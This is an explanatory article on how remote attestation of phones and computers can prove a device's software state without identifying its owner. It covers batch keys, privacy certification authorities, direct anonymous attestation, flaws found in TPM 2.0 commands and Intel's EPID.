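# Proving that a device follows the rules without identifying its owner

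## What does a device check reveal about the owner?

Remote attestation lets a phone, computer or other device prove to a distant party what hardware it contains and what software it runs. The proof, called an attestation, is a signed statement from secure hardware, which is a chip or part of a chip that holds keys the owner cannot read or change. Banks use these checks to reject phones that an attacker may have modified, game companies use them to keep out cheats, and employers use them to confirm that a laptop requesting company files is one of theirs.

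A signature that convinces the distant party may also reveal which device signed. Because most personal devices have one owner, this can help identify the owner. How much a check reveals depends on which key makes the signature, who receives it and what records they keep.

Interest in checking every processor comes largely from AI governance. Researchers in that field have proposed that the chips used to train and run large AI models should prove in hardware that they follow agreed rules. Such a requirement might later extend to ordinary processors, and the records would then concern nearly everyone who owns a computer.

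### How a check works

The procedure uses digital signatures. A device signs with a private key that never leaves the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. Apple's *Attestation process security* describes the steps for devices that an employer or school manages, and other manufacturers' systems work in a broadly similar way.

The Secure Enclave is the part of an Apple chip that guards keys. It generates a key pair during manufacture, and Apple records the public key. This key lasts as long as the device and, according to Apple, acts as a unique identifier.

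Each time the device starts, it measures each program it loads by computing a hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the program. The chip stores the hashes in hardware registers. A hash reveals nothing about an unknown program, but anyone with a list of known programs and their hashes can use the hash to identify a program on the list.

Someone who later wants proof sends the device a challenge, a fresh random value that Apple calls a freshness code. Without it, an attacker could record one valid reply and reuse it indefinitely. The Secure Enclave builds its reply from the identifiers of the chip and main circuit board, the stored hashes, the freshness code and the public half of another key that the device will use from then on. It signs the reply with a key that Apple's activation records link to the factory key.

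Apple's servers check the signature, trace it through the activation record to the manufacturing record, and compare the component identifiers with those recorded at the factory. If any check fails, they issue no certificate. Otherwise, they compare the hashes with those of official software builds and write the matching version number into a certificate. If no build matches, they omit the field or leave it blank. The employer's server then receives the certificate and decides whether to let the device in.

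On the receiving side, the checker examines the attestation, as Apple's servers do here, and the relying party acts on the result, as the employer does. One company may fill both roles. The standards use the word "Attester" for different parties. The IETF, which maintains the internet's protocols, uses it in its general standard, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, for the device that gives evidence about itself. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) uses it for the checker, which the general standard calls the "Verifier".

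### From a log entry to a name

If a processor must pass one check a day and signs every reply with the same key, the checker's log holds 365 entries with that key after a year. Each entry records a date, a time, a network address and a software version, but no name. If the owner buys something during that year from an online shop that requires the same check, the shop can store the key with the owner's name and delivery address. Anyone who holds both records can then link the owner's name to all 365 entries, including those from before the purchase. A single login to a named account that requires the check would also allow this.

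Clearing the browser or moving house does not stop the owner from being identified, because the key is built into the chip. If the owner sells the device, the new owner's log entries appear under the previous owner's name until another record corrects the error.

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip for computers. Every TPM has a permanent key pair, the endorsement key, with a certificate showing that the chip is genuine. The obvious design is for the TPM to sign with that key, but Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, rejects it because all of the user's transactions would then be linkable to each other.

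The shoe buyer lacked unlinkability, the property that nobody can recognise two proofs from one device as coming from the same device. Davidson and colleagues state it as a requirement that a website cannot determine whether two visits came from one client or two.

The anonymity set is the group of devices that could equally well have produced a given proof. In the example, the set contains one device. A protection's value is roughly the number of devices it adds to the set.

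Full unlinkability does not suit every service. A shop, for example, may need to notice that one device has opened fifty accounts. It can do this with a pseudonym, a label that stays the same for one device within one context or period, such as a single website or month, but that nobody can match with the device's labels elsewhere. Two shops that compare their lists therefore cannot tell which devices have visited both.

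Comparing lists is a form of collusion, in which two parties combine their records to identify a user. Davidson and colleagues assume that colluding parties have access to the same information. On that assumption, if one company runs both the checker and the website, the checker's promise not to tell the website who is visiting gives users little protection.

### Anonymity, secrecy and control

An owner might object to a device check because it can identify them, expose what is on the device, or penalise them for changing the device. A remedy for one of these problems may not solve the others.

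Apps use Google's Play Integrity service to check an Android phone. The app's server receives a verdict, whose fields are listed in Google's *Integrity verdicts*. Some optional fields show whether the phone has apps from outside Google Play, and whether any running app could capture the screen or control the device. The verdict gives categories but no app names, so it reveals less about what is on the owner's phone than a list of apps would.

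Other fields affect the owner's control over the device. On Android 13 and later, the standard label for a sound device requires hardware-backed proof that the bootloader is locked and that the operating system is a certified image from the manufacturer. The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system, and an owner has to unlock it to install a different one. Doing so loses the standard label, even if the replacement system is secure. Hiding the owner's name would not resolve the objection, which is to being refused. Conversely, a check that accepted any software but was signed with one permanent key would leave the owner free to modify the device but would track every use of it.

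The hardware alone does not determine who controls which software is acceptable. According to A-SIT Plus' *Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation*, a service that reads Android's underlying attestations directly can choose to accept an organisation's own operating system, provided that the phone is locked to it and verifies it at start-up. Play Integrity's official verdicts do not offer that option. Play Integrity is disputed because whoever writes the list of acceptable software decides which systems pass the check.

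### One key for a hundred thousand devices

The simplest way to hide a device's identity is to give many devices the same key. Camenisch considers the extreme case, in which every TPM in the world contains the same private key. A verifier could not tell one chip from another. But if somebody extracted the key from a single chip and published it, the scheme would fail, because verifiers could no longer tell real chips from fakes.

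Manufacturers therefore share each key across a batch of devices. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passwordless login standards, has a policy of one attestation key pair per 100,000 devices. Ackermann explained the reasoning in a discussion of the web's login standard. If a manufacturer puts one key in ten million devices and the key leaks from one of them, all ten million become suspect. With batches of 100,000, the same leak makes one per cent of them suspect. Yubico makes hardware login keys, and its *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata* states that each certificate should cover at least 100,000 devices to protect privacy.

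Android took the same approach. Manufacturers had to install a batch key provided by Google on every device with Android 8.0 or later (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). At least 100,000 devices share each key, according to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026).

A key shared by a batch of 100,000 phones hides its user well only from someone who knows little else about them. If the world had three billion phones in batches of that size, there would be 30,000 batches, so learning a phone's batch would cut the number of candidates by a factor of 30,000. If each batch were spread evenly, a town with 100,000 phones would have only about three from any given batch.

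Android batch keys have leaked repeatedly, and A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how. A keybox is the file of attestation keys and certificates that a manufacturer loads onto a phone. It is normally encrypted so that only the intended phone's secure hardware can open it, which makes a copy useless. But Android's reference code and suppliers' test tools commonly include a development mode that accepts unencrypted keys. When a manufacturer or supplier used that mode on phones it sold, anyone able to read the phone's storage could copy the key and sign with it on other devices. Google's rules forbid this, but fully automated certification tests for it are impractical, so Google relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and on audits.

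People who modify Android phones trade these keys, because a leaked one can make a phone with altered software look unaltered. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, which are no longer trusted, and a checker should reject any signature made with one. Since all phones in a batch share the same key, revoking it also affects every honest owner in the batch, whose phone may fail checks because of a factory's mistake.

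It is less clear how well revocation keeps up with leaks. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that traded keys commonly last from days to a couple of weeks before Google revokes them. The *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, written by the German interior ministry (BMI) for its planned national identity wallet, says that Google updates the revocation list too seldom and that publicly available leaked keys regularly still work. Both can be true if new keys keep leaking, because some will still work on any given day even if each is revoked fairly quickly. The German project plans to keep its own blocklist of leaked keys and to add separate software that looks for signs of a modified phone.

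A leaked batch key doesn't expose the owners in the batch, but the checker can no longer trust signatures made with it. The size of the batch determines both how many devices an owner can hide among and how many devices can no longer be trusted after one leak, so any gain in privacy brings an equal loss of resilience.

### A middleman who swaps the identity

Alternatively, each device can keep a unique key but show it to only one party. In the original TPM design, that party was a privacy certification authority, or privacy CA. As Camenisch describes it, the chip makes a new key pair and sends the public key to the privacy CA, authenticated with the chip's permanent endorsement key. If the endorsement key is on its list of valid chips, the privacy CA issues a certificate for the new key. The chip then presents this certificate to the website, which learns that the key belongs to a genuine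 TPM but nothing about which one.

A leaked key now disqualifies one chip instead of a batch, because the privacy CA can remove a single endorsement key from its list. It can also refuse a chip that requests suspiciously many certificates, a sign that somebody has copied its key. But both measures require the privacy CA to know which chip is making the request. If it colludes with the website, or its records reach the website in some other way, the website can identify the chip. Camenisch also points out that the privacy CA takes part in every transaction, so it must be constantly available and yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline.

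Android's current system, remote key provisioning, is an improved privacy CA that operates on a very large scale. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) presented it as a replacement for secret keys installed in factories. Each phone generates its own permanent key pair. The manufacturer collects the public half and uploads it to Google, and the private half never leaves the secure hardware. Once online, the phone generates a supply of attestation keys and sends their public halves to Google in a request signed with the permanent key. Google returns certificates for these keys, and the phone assigns a different key to each app.

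The phone collects certificates in advance, so Google does not have to take part each time an app reads an attestation. Google learns that a phone has refilled its supply, which reveals much less than a list of what the phone did. Google can also stop refilling a phone whose software is known to be compromised, without affecting other phones from the same production line.

Google divides the work between servers to keep itself from recording which phone received which attestation keys. One server verifies the phone's permanent key but does not receive the attestation keys. It passes a temporary code to a second server, which uses the code to confirm that the attestation keys came from an approved phone and then certifies them without learning which one. Bires concludes that Google cannot link an attestation key to the device that requested it. According to Google's 2026 white paper, the service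 also keeps no persistent signing records.

These precautions are sensible, but they all operate inside one company. Pooling the two servers' data would restore the mapping, and an owner cannot see from outside whether this happens. The white paper cites independent audits of the certificate service as evidence of how Google governs it. Those audits give owners a reason to trust the company, but a weaker one than a design in which the mapping never exists would give them.

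The swap can even leave an owner more exposed to other parties than a batch key did. Willden (2023), an engineer working on the system, pointed this out for web browsers. A browser is one app, so it received one certificate, and every website that requested an attestation saw that certificate for about 30 days. Two websites comparing certificates could therefore tell that they had seen the same phone, whereas a match under the old scheme could have come from any of 100,000 phones. Willden called this "a little worse for user privacy" and said that Google was considering separate certificates for each site.

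Certificates lasted up to two months in Bires's account, but by August 2026 Google had phones replacing them every 14 days. According to the white paper, colluding issuers of digital credentials could still link two keys if the same app generated both within one 14-day period. A wallet company could prevent this, under the paper's suggested fix, by checking the phone's attestation once on its own server and then issuing its own temporary certificates, so that credential issuers never receive the original. The wallet company would then be a second middleman and would have its own enrolment records to protect.

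The remote provisioning requirement doesn't cover older phones. Bires announced that it would start with Android 13, whereas A-SIT Plus dates it to Android 15. Batch keys and their leaks will persist for as long as the earlier phones are in use.

### How Google and Apple handle identity today

Most app developers use a service from the maker of the operating system instead of reading raw attestations themselves. The two main services differ in who learns what about the owner.

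Google performs the device check in Play Integrity. *Terms of Service and data safety* lists the data Google always collects when an app uses the service: the app's name, version and signing certificate, the app's licence status for the accounts signed in on the phone, a key attestation certificate and a device token. Google promises not to share this data with third parties and to delete it after a fixed period, but the document does not specify how long that period is.

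The developer gets much less. The verdict contains the time of the request, the labels for the app and device, and whether the signed-in account obtained the app from Google Play, but no device number or account name. Developers can also choose to receive the Android version and a rough measure, on a four-level scale, of how often the app requested checks on that phone in the past hour. The terms forbid developers from using the service to fingerprint or track individual users or devices.

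One optional feature does keep information about a phone over time. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* describes three yes-or-no values that a developer can attach to a phone, for example to mark one that has already used up a free trial. Google stores the values on its own servers for three years after the last access, and they survive a factory reset. Three such values allow only eight combinations, far too few to single out a phone. But each value set to "yes" also carries the month it last changed, which raises the number of possible records over three years to about 50,000. The only barrier to using these records to tell phones apart is that Google's terms forbid it.

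Apple's App Attest gives each installation of an app its own key. The app creates the key in the Secure Enclave and gets a one-time challenge from the developer's server. The phone then sends Apple a hardware attestation, and Apple returns a certificate for the new key. Apple's *Mitigate fraud with App Attest and DeviceCheck* describes this certificate as anonymous and free of hardware identifiers. Apple thus acts as a privacy CA for apps, but it has little further role after issuing the certificate. The phone signs later requests by itself, and the developer's server verifies them without contacting Apple.

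The installation key is a pseudonym in the strict sense. According to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), it survives updates and ends when the owner reinstalls the app or restores the device. Two developers who compare keys find no match. The key is not meant to make the user anonymous to a single developer, and it doesn't, since Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* instructs developers to store the key and associate it with the user. Customers of a banking app lose no anonymity this way because the bank already knows who they are, but in an app that people use without an account, the key is a stable label for as long as the app stays installed.

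Apple also keeps more information than the certificate shows. It offers developers an approximate count of the keys that an app has created on a given device over the past 30 days, to help them catch a single phone that supplies valid signatures to many tampered copies of the app. To produce that count, Apple must have some record connecting the keys to the device. The German wallet project lists the need to contact Apple's servers for this figure as an additional privacy risk, because it could enable tracking by Apple. A companion service, DeviceCheck, stores two yes-or-no values and a timestamp per device for each developer, and these persist even after the owner erases the device and passes it on.

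Apple extended App Attest to Macs with macOS 27. On a Mac, App Attest accepts a key only if the computer runs in full security mode and has System Integrity Protection switched on. This protection blocks changes to system files. Apple lets owners turn it off, but their Macs will then fail the check.

Both companies keep app developers from following a device from one app to the next. This is a substantial protection, since there are many developers and some would certainly try. But the companies themselves can still recognise the device. A phone that Google or Apple can recognise even after a complete reset has a permanent identity in that company's records, and its owner's privacy depends on the company's policies and on what a government may require of the company. The designers of the TPM had already concluded that a middleman who knows every chip was a weak point. For version 1.2 of the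 chip, they adopted direct anonymous attestation, which draws on group signatures. A group signature shows that the signer belongs to a group without showing which member signed.

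## How does direct anonymous attestation hide which chip is answering?

Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of Hewlett-Packard published direct anonymous attestation (DAA) in 2004. In an ordinary group signature scheme, a manager admits the members and can later open any signature to find out who made it. DAA keeps the manager, now called the issuer, but nobody, including the issuer, has a key that can open a signature and identify the chip that made it.

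The issuer still sees the chip's identity once, when the chip joins the group. DAA therefore has to stop the issuer from recognising the chip afterwards, even if the issuer and a relying party pool their records. When the chip joins, the issuer signs a number it cannot see, which is called a blind signature. The chip later proves to the relying party that it holds such a signature, using a zero-knowledge proof that reveals nothing else. Unlike a privacy CA, a DAA issuer has no record of which chip made which proof.

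### Proving knowledge of a number without revealing it

DAA relies throughout on a type of proof devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. It is easiest to follow with small numbers, working modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose a chip has the secret x = 7 and has published y = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. It can show that it knows x as follows:

1. The chip picks a random number r, say 4, and sends t = 2⁴ = 16.
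2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, say 3.
3. The chip sends s = r − c·x = 4 − 21 = −17. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so −17 counts as 5.
4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ · yᶜ equals t. Here 2⁵ · 13³ leaves 16, as it should.

A cheat who guessed the challenge in advance could prepare an answer to it, but could not answer a different one, because anyone who can answer two challenges for the same t can work out x. For instance, the right answer to c = 4 would be 9, and 5 − 9 = −4, which counts as 7, the secret. A single answer reveals nothing about x, because r is random and the verifier never learns it.

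Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which finding x from y is infeasible. The chip can also produce the proof without a live challenger by computing c as a hash of t and a message, which turns the proof into a signature on that message. If the same secret appears in two equations, the chip can prove this by using the same r for both. DAA needs this to tie a chip's pseudonym to its credential.

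### Joining the group

The issuer chooses two large secret primes and publishes their product, n, along with three other numbers, Z, R and S. Anyone can raise a number to a power modulo n, but taking roots modulo n appears to require the two primes. The strong RSA assumption states that nobody without them can feasibly take a number and find any root of it at all. Camenisch describes the joining procedure, which runs as follows in slightly simplified form:

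1. The chip picks a secret f and a random number j, and sends U = Rᶠ · Sʲ. The random j hides f completely, since U could contain any value of f.
2. The chip proves, in Schnorr's way, that it knows the f and j inside U.
3. The issuer confirms that U came from a genuine TPM. It encrypts a random number with the chip's public endorsement key, and the chip decrypts the number and returns a hash of it combined with U.
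4. The issuer picks a random prime e and a random number k. It computes A, the e-th root of Z / (U · Sᵏ), and sends back A, e and k.
5. The issuer proves that it computed A correctly, and the chip adds j and k to get v.

In step 3 the chip decrypts instead of signing because a signature made with its endorsement key would be lasting evidence, which anyone could check, that this particular chip had taken part (Chen, Page and Smart, 2010, *On the Design and Implementation of an Efficient DAA Scheme*). The proof in step 5 also protects the owner, because without it a dishonest issuer could build A in a way that let it recognise the chip later.

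Raising A to the power e undoes the root, so the finished credential satisfies

Z = Aᵉ · Rᶠ · Sᵛ (mod n)

The lengths below are the examples that Camenisch gives.

| Symbol | Meaning | Length | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Product of the issuer's two secret primes | 2,048 bits | Everyone |
| Z, R, S | Fixed numbers in the issuer's public key | Up to 2,048 bits | Everyone |
| f | The chip's secret | 208 bits | The chip |
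| v | Random number that hides f | 2,536 bits | The chip |
| e | Prime chosen for this credential | 368 bits | The issuer and the host computer |
| A | The root that only the issuer could compute | Up to 2,048 bits | The issuer and the host computer |

In the full scheme, the chip splits f into two halves, each with its own R, so that the issuer can use a shorter e, which is faster to find. The numbers A, e and v form the issuer's signature on f. Forging a signature would require taking a root modulo n without knowing the prime factors of n.

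### Signing and verifying

If the chip showed A to every website, A would identify it just as a serial number would. The host computer therefore disguises A before each proof. It picks a random number w, divides A by Sʷ to get a new number A′, and adds e·w to v. Raising A′ to the power e introduces a division by Sᵉʷ, which the larger v cancels. The credential equation still holds, but A′ looks like a new random number.

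The relying party receives A′ and a Schnorr proof that the sender knows values of e, f and v that satisfy the equation. It checks the proof using only the issuer's public key, so it never has to contact the issuer. Even if the two compare their records, they find no matching values, because the issuer has A, e, k and U, while the relying party has a random-looking A′ and answers masked by random numbers.

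The proof is also a signature on a message, usually the public half of a new attestation key. The chip then uses the private half to sign the hashes of the software it has loaded. DAA hides which chip is answering, but the relying party still sees those hashes in full.

A chip can hide only among the chips that hold credentials under the same issuer key. If an issuer used a different public key for each chip, every chip would be identifiable, yet all the proofs would still verify. Owners therefore need assurance that everyone sees the same key. Camenisch suggests that one representative could check for all users that the issuer formed its key properly. If that representative also published the key, owners could compare it with the one they were given.

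### One secret, many pseudonyms

So that a relying party can notice when one chip answers implausibly often, every DAA signature carries a pseudonym:

N = hᶠ (mod Γ)

Here h is a hash of a chosen name, f is the secret in the chip's credential, and Γ is a large prime that the issuer publishes. The signature includes a proof that the pseudonym uses the same f as the credential, so a chip cannot make up pseudonyms at will.

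A chip always produces the same pseudonym N for the same name. A different name gives a different h, and nobody can feasibly tell whether two pseudonyms with different h came from the same chip. This relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption that, given g, gᶠ and h, no practical method can distinguish hᶠ from a random number. If the host picks h at random each time, no two proofs match.

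Ge and Tate, in *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, suggest joining the server's name to the date, so that visits can be linked only if they are to the same server on the same day. If an owner visits a shop and a forum twice each on Monday and twice each on Tuesday, and the two sites later pool their records, the attestations let them link the eight visits only into four pairs, one for each site on each day.

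| Name put into the hash | What the two sites can match |
|---|---|
| A random value each time | Nothing: eight unrelated proofs |
| The site's name and the date | Four pairs, one for each site on each day |
| The site's name alone | Two sets of four, one for each site |
| One name shared by both sites | All eight visits |

To illustrate the daily rule with the small numbers used earlier, suppose the chip's secret is f = 7 and "shop, Monday" hashes to 3. The chip's pseudonym is then 3⁷ mod 23 = 2 on both of Monday's visits to the shop. Another chip with f = 5 would show 13, so the shop can tell the two apart. If "shop, Tuesday" hashes to 4, the first chip shows 8, and the shop cannot connect it with Monday's 2. If the forum's names for the same two days hash to 9 and 6, the forum sees 4 and then 3.

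The last row of the table shows a practical weakness, because the owner's privacy depends on who uses which name. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, point out that the scheme does not specify how names should work, or how an owner can tell which companies and services share one. The owner's computer could keep a list of names and who uses them, but they consider this infeasible for most ordinary users once a key has served many applications for a long time. However, different issuers cannot link a chip's pseudonyms, because the chip derives a separate f for each issuer's key.

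Researchers call this property user-controlled linkability. The term overstates the owner's power, because in Camenisch's description the verifier chooses whether the name is random or fixed. The owner can decline to answer, but the verifier can then refuse to serve them.

Camenisch also proposes a way to count a chip's proofs without letting websites profile its owner. The chip first shows a long-lived pseudonym to a counting service. If the count looks normal, the service issues a one-time credential containing a serial number that is hidden from the service. The chip then uses this credential at the website, where it proves it is genuine under a random name. The counting service gets no record of what the owner did at the website, and the website never receives a stable pseudonym. Each visit requires an extra exchange.

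### What the chip does and what the computer does

TPMs are small, slow chips, so DAA gives them only the work that security requires. The chip does the calculations that involve f and v. The host computer stores A and e, disguises A, and assembles and sends the signature. Malicious software on the host cannot sign without the chip, because it never obtains f.

Malicious software on the host can destroy the owner's anonymity by attaching a serial number to every message. DAA therefore guarantees privacy only while the host follows the protocol, although Camenisch notes that removing the malicious software restores it. The designers lost little by accepting this limit, since the host controls everything the chip sends to the outside world. But an owner who cannot inspect or replace the operating system has to trust its maker not to add an identifier.

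DAA was also easy to extend because it leaves so much to the host. An issuer can sign other facts along with f, such as an expiry date or the resources a laptop may use, and the owner can later reveal some and hide the rest. This requires new software on the host but no change to the chip. A company could issue such credentials to its laptops so that employees have no password to enter on a fake login page.

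Even with the host's help, the original RSA version placed a heavy load on the TPM. Chen and colleagues estimated that it used around 10 per cent of the TPM's resources. They compared it with their own elliptic-curve version, simulating the TPM as a 33 MHz processor and using an ordinary desktop processor for the relying party.

| Task | RSA version | Elliptic-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's work to join | 73 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
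| Chip's work to sign | 33.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Relying party's work to verify | About 0.2 seconds | About 0.05 seconds |

Both versions ran purely in software. Real TPMs usually contain circuits that speed up RSA, so the times are a guide to the relative amounts of computation but don't predict how long an owner would have waited. However, Chen and colleagues set the elliptic-curve version to a higher security level, so its advantage is somewhat larger than it appears in the table.

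Elliptic curves provide the saving because they allow shorter numbers. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point P by a number f is easy, but recovering f from P and f·P is infeasible. The curve that Chen and colleagues chose uses 256-bit numbers and gives about the same security as 3,000-bit RSA.

The credential consists of three points, A, B and C. The issuer has two secret numbers, x and y, and the chip has a secret number f. The issuer picks a random point A, computes B = y·A and C = x·(A + f·B), and returns all three points. It can compute C without knowing f because the chip has sent it f·P and it knows which multiple of P it used for A. To disguise the credential, the host multiplies all three points by the same random number, which preserves the relationships between them.

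The relying party checks those relationships with a pairing, a function that takes two points and returns a number. Multiplying either point by x raises the result to the power x. The relying party can therefore use public points computed from x and y to confirm that B and C are the right multiples, without learning x or y. Pairings take a lot of computation, but only the host and the relying party need them.

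Brickell, Chen and Li (2008), in *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation*, proposed the first version of DAA that used pairings, with much shorter keys and signatures than the RSA scheme. Chen (2010) then reduced the chip's work to two exponentiations for joining and three for signing, exponentiation being the operation that takes the most computation. Within weeks, Brickell and Li (2010), in *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources*, reported a design about five times more efficient on the chip than Chen's. More recently, *Direct Anonymous Attestation With Optimal TPM Signing Efficiency* presented a scheme in which signing takes the chip only as much work as an ordinary, non-anonymous signature, whether or not the proofs are linkable. The chip's speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to reject DAA.

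### A shared name exposed the chip

The original scheme came with a security proof, but Smyth and colleagues found that an issuer and a relying party could together identify a chip. A chip gives the issuer a pseudonym based on the issuer's name when it joins, and gives the relying party a pseudonym based on that party's name when it signs under a fixed name. The original scheme computed both pseudonyms the same way, so they were identical if the issuer and the relying party used the same name. The issuer had recorded which chip sent the first pseudonym, so the two parties could trace the signature to that chip.

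The anonymity guarantee failed for linkable signatures when the party registering the chips and the party checking them shared a name. Signatures made under a random name were safe. The two parties could easily share a name, since an online service might well register its customers' chips and later check them under a single company name. *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) later described a special case that even an eavesdropper could exploit.

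A small change repairs the scheme. The chip's side puts a 0 in front of the name before hashing it to join and a 1 before hashing it to sign, so the results differ even if the names are the same. In 2015 Smyth and colleagues checked the repaired scheme with an automated tool and found that an adversary who controls the issuer and has seen signatures from two chips cannot tell which of them made a new one. The tool treats the underlying cryptography as unbreakable, so it can find errors in how a protocol uses that cryptography but not weaknesses in the mathematics.

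Their analysis also separates the guarantees that depend on an honest issuer from those that don't. Anonymity and unlinkability hold even if the issuer is dishonest, which helps owners because they seldom choose the issuer. The guarantees that protect relying parties, such as the impossibility of signing without a genuine TPM, require an honest issuer. A corrupt one could, for example, give an accomplice a new credential for every signature, so that no two signatures ever matched.

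### The faults in TPM 2.0

TPM 2.0, the chip's next major version, replaced the RSA scheme with a few general commands from which software designers could build several elliptic-curve schemes. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, a 2017 paper by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, described flaws in those commands. For all of these flaws, the paper assumes an attacker who controls the host computer and can send the chip any command.

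One problem concerned forgery. A host should not be able to sign a message that the chip has not approved. The published proof of this was wrong, and Camenisch and colleagues judged that no valid proof seemed possible for the commands as they stood. They did not demonstrate an actual forgery.

The other faults came from letting the host choose any point g for the chip to use in its Schnorr proof. The chip returns E = gʳ and later s = r + c·f, where c is the challenge and f is the chip's secret. The host divides gˢ by E to remove r, then takes the c-th root to get gᶠ, its chosen point raised to the secret power.

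The host can feed each result back in to obtain g raised to f, f², f³ and so on, and a long series of these values makes f much easier to find. Security falls from 128 bits to 85 on the type of 256-bit curve that these schemes commonly use. Finding f still takes a very large amount of computation, but about nine trillion times less than the designers intended.

The same trick can strip anonymity from past signatures. Even an unlinkable signature contains a random h and the matching hᶠ. An attacker who has collected old signatures and later takes over a computer can feed each h to its chip and see whether the answer matches. This attack breaks forward anonymity, the guarantee that signatures made on an honest computer stay anonymous even if an attacker compromises it afterwards. For example, malware that infects a computer could expose an anonymous website visit its owner made a year earlier.

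An earlier proposal to repair the forgery proof created a new privacy risk by making the chip add its own random number to each signature. A chip sabotaged during manufacture could hide its identity in that number, and the host could not detect it. Proposals to stop the host from choosing g either required too much of the chip or ruled out some DAA schemes.

Camenisch and colleagues made small changes to the existing commands that close the hidden channel and protect the secret from a host that chooses its own g. The revised commands also let designers prove that schemes built on them are secure. When the paper appeared, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, had accepted some of the changes for the next revision and was reviewing the rest. Because the commands are part of the chip, owners can get the fix only through a new chip or a firmware update.

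Mistakes of this kind have been common. Chen and colleagues mention a flaw in another early pairing version, which its designers had to fix. In *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues found that the existing security definitions for DAA could class insecure protocols as secure, though Smyth and colleagues observe that this criticism concerns accountability and does not affect the definition of privacy. None of these errors undermines the basic idea of proving possession of a hidden signature, but they are a reason to be cautious about fixing any one version permanently in every processor. Another reason is that a large quantum computer could break both the RSA and elliptic-curve forms. *A Framework for Efficient Lattice based DAA* (2019) explores a replacement for them.

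### Widely standardised and rarely used

Few privacy technologies have had as much support from standards bodies as direct anonymous attestation (DAA). TPM 1.2 made the RSA version mandatory, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted that specification in 2009. TPM 2.0 moved to elliptic curves. *Group Signatures on Mobile Devices* (Potzmader, Winter and colleagues) reports that ISO/IEC 20008, the international standard for anonymous signatures, includes the RSA version, and that its draft second part defined seven schemes, including an elliptic-curve version of DAA. Work on fitting DAA into the internet's general attestation standard was still under way in 2021, when *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues) proposed adding the DAA issuer as a new role.

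Far fewer computers have used DAA than contain a chip that supports it. Smyth and colleagues cite one estimate that manufacturers had put TPM 1.2 chips into more than 500 million computers, and another that only 5 per cent of the chips were on, as owners had to switch them on themselves. If both estimates held at the same time, about 25 million chips were on, and Smyth and colleagues suspect that significantly fewer were in active use. Most computers with a TPM therefore could not have produced a DAA signature even if a website had asked for one. Newer computers often ship with the TPM already on, but DAA still needs issuers to run the joining step and websites that request the proofs.

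DAA got a second chance in login standards. The FIDO Alliance wrote a specification for an elliptic-curve version, and in 2017 Camenisch and colleagues were discussing their corrections with the alliance. WebAuthn, the web standard for passwordless login, listed this version among its attestation types in 2019 but dropped it in the next edition, in 2021. Makers of login keys could already protect privacy with batch keys, which are far simpler to build. One variant of DAA, called EPID, did reach large numbers of ordinary computers, because Intel built it into its chipsets and processors.

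## How did Intel's EPID work in practice, and why was it withdrawn?

Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) has been the largest trial of anonymous attestation in ordinary processors. Intel built it into chipsets from 2008 and processors from 2011, and later ran a free service that checked EPID signatures for one family of uses. Intel closed that service in 2025. Its replacement gives every machine its own certificate, which anonymous attestation was designed to avoid.

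### Stolen keys that nobody has published

Ernie Brickell, one of the designers of DAA, developed EPID with his Intel colleague Jiangtao Li to fix how DAA deals with stolen keys. If a DAA chip signs under a random name each time, verifiers can reject a stolen key only once they have a copy of it, so a thief who keeps the key private can go on using it. If the chip signs under a fixed name, a verifier can block that name but can also link the owner's visits. Privacy advocates disliked fixed names for that reason, according to *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007).

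With EPID, the issuer can block the chip that made a particular signature without learning which chip it was, and the signatures of all other chips stay unlinkable. Brickell and Li rejected an ordinary group signature scheme, in which a manager can identify the signer of any signature. That would have made blocking easy, but it would also have let the manager trace people without their knowledge. An EPID device receives the list of blocked signatures and can check whether one of them is its own. If none is, nobody can trace the device, including the issuer.

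The rest of the scheme resembles DAA. Brickell and Li gave the example of a driving licence with a chip in it. A restaurant could confirm that a customer was of legal age, but if the customer returned the next night, the restaurant could not tell that it had checked the same licence before.

Signing was fast enough to be practical. A later version used pairings instead of RSA, and *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, a set of slides by Brickell and Li, gives a signing time of less than 20 milliseconds.

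### Billions of keys in groups of millions

Intel's white paper *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* (September 2016) states that more than 2.5 billion EPID credentials had been issued since 2008. This fits the commonly quoted figure of 2.4 billion keys by 2016. However, an Intel developer article says the company announced a total of over 4.5 billion that year. Neither document explains how Intel counted. Both figures are for keys, so they don't show how many computers ever used one.

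Intel fused an EPID key into each chip during manufacture. It used the keys to secure firmware updates and two-factor logins, and to let film services confirm that a PC would protect a stream from copying. The issuer generated and distributed the private keys and then, according to the developer article, destroyed its own copies.

Making keys in the factory protected anonymity less than the original design, in which the chip obtains its credential without revealing its secret. In an introduction to EPID for programmers, Brickell and Li (2009) had listed as a requirement that the issuer know none of the private keys. Anyone who kept a copy of a chip's key could recognise every signature the chip made, by computing the pseudonym that key would produce and comparing it with the one in the signature. Chips with factory-made keys were therefore anonymous to Intel only if Intel had deleted its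 copies.

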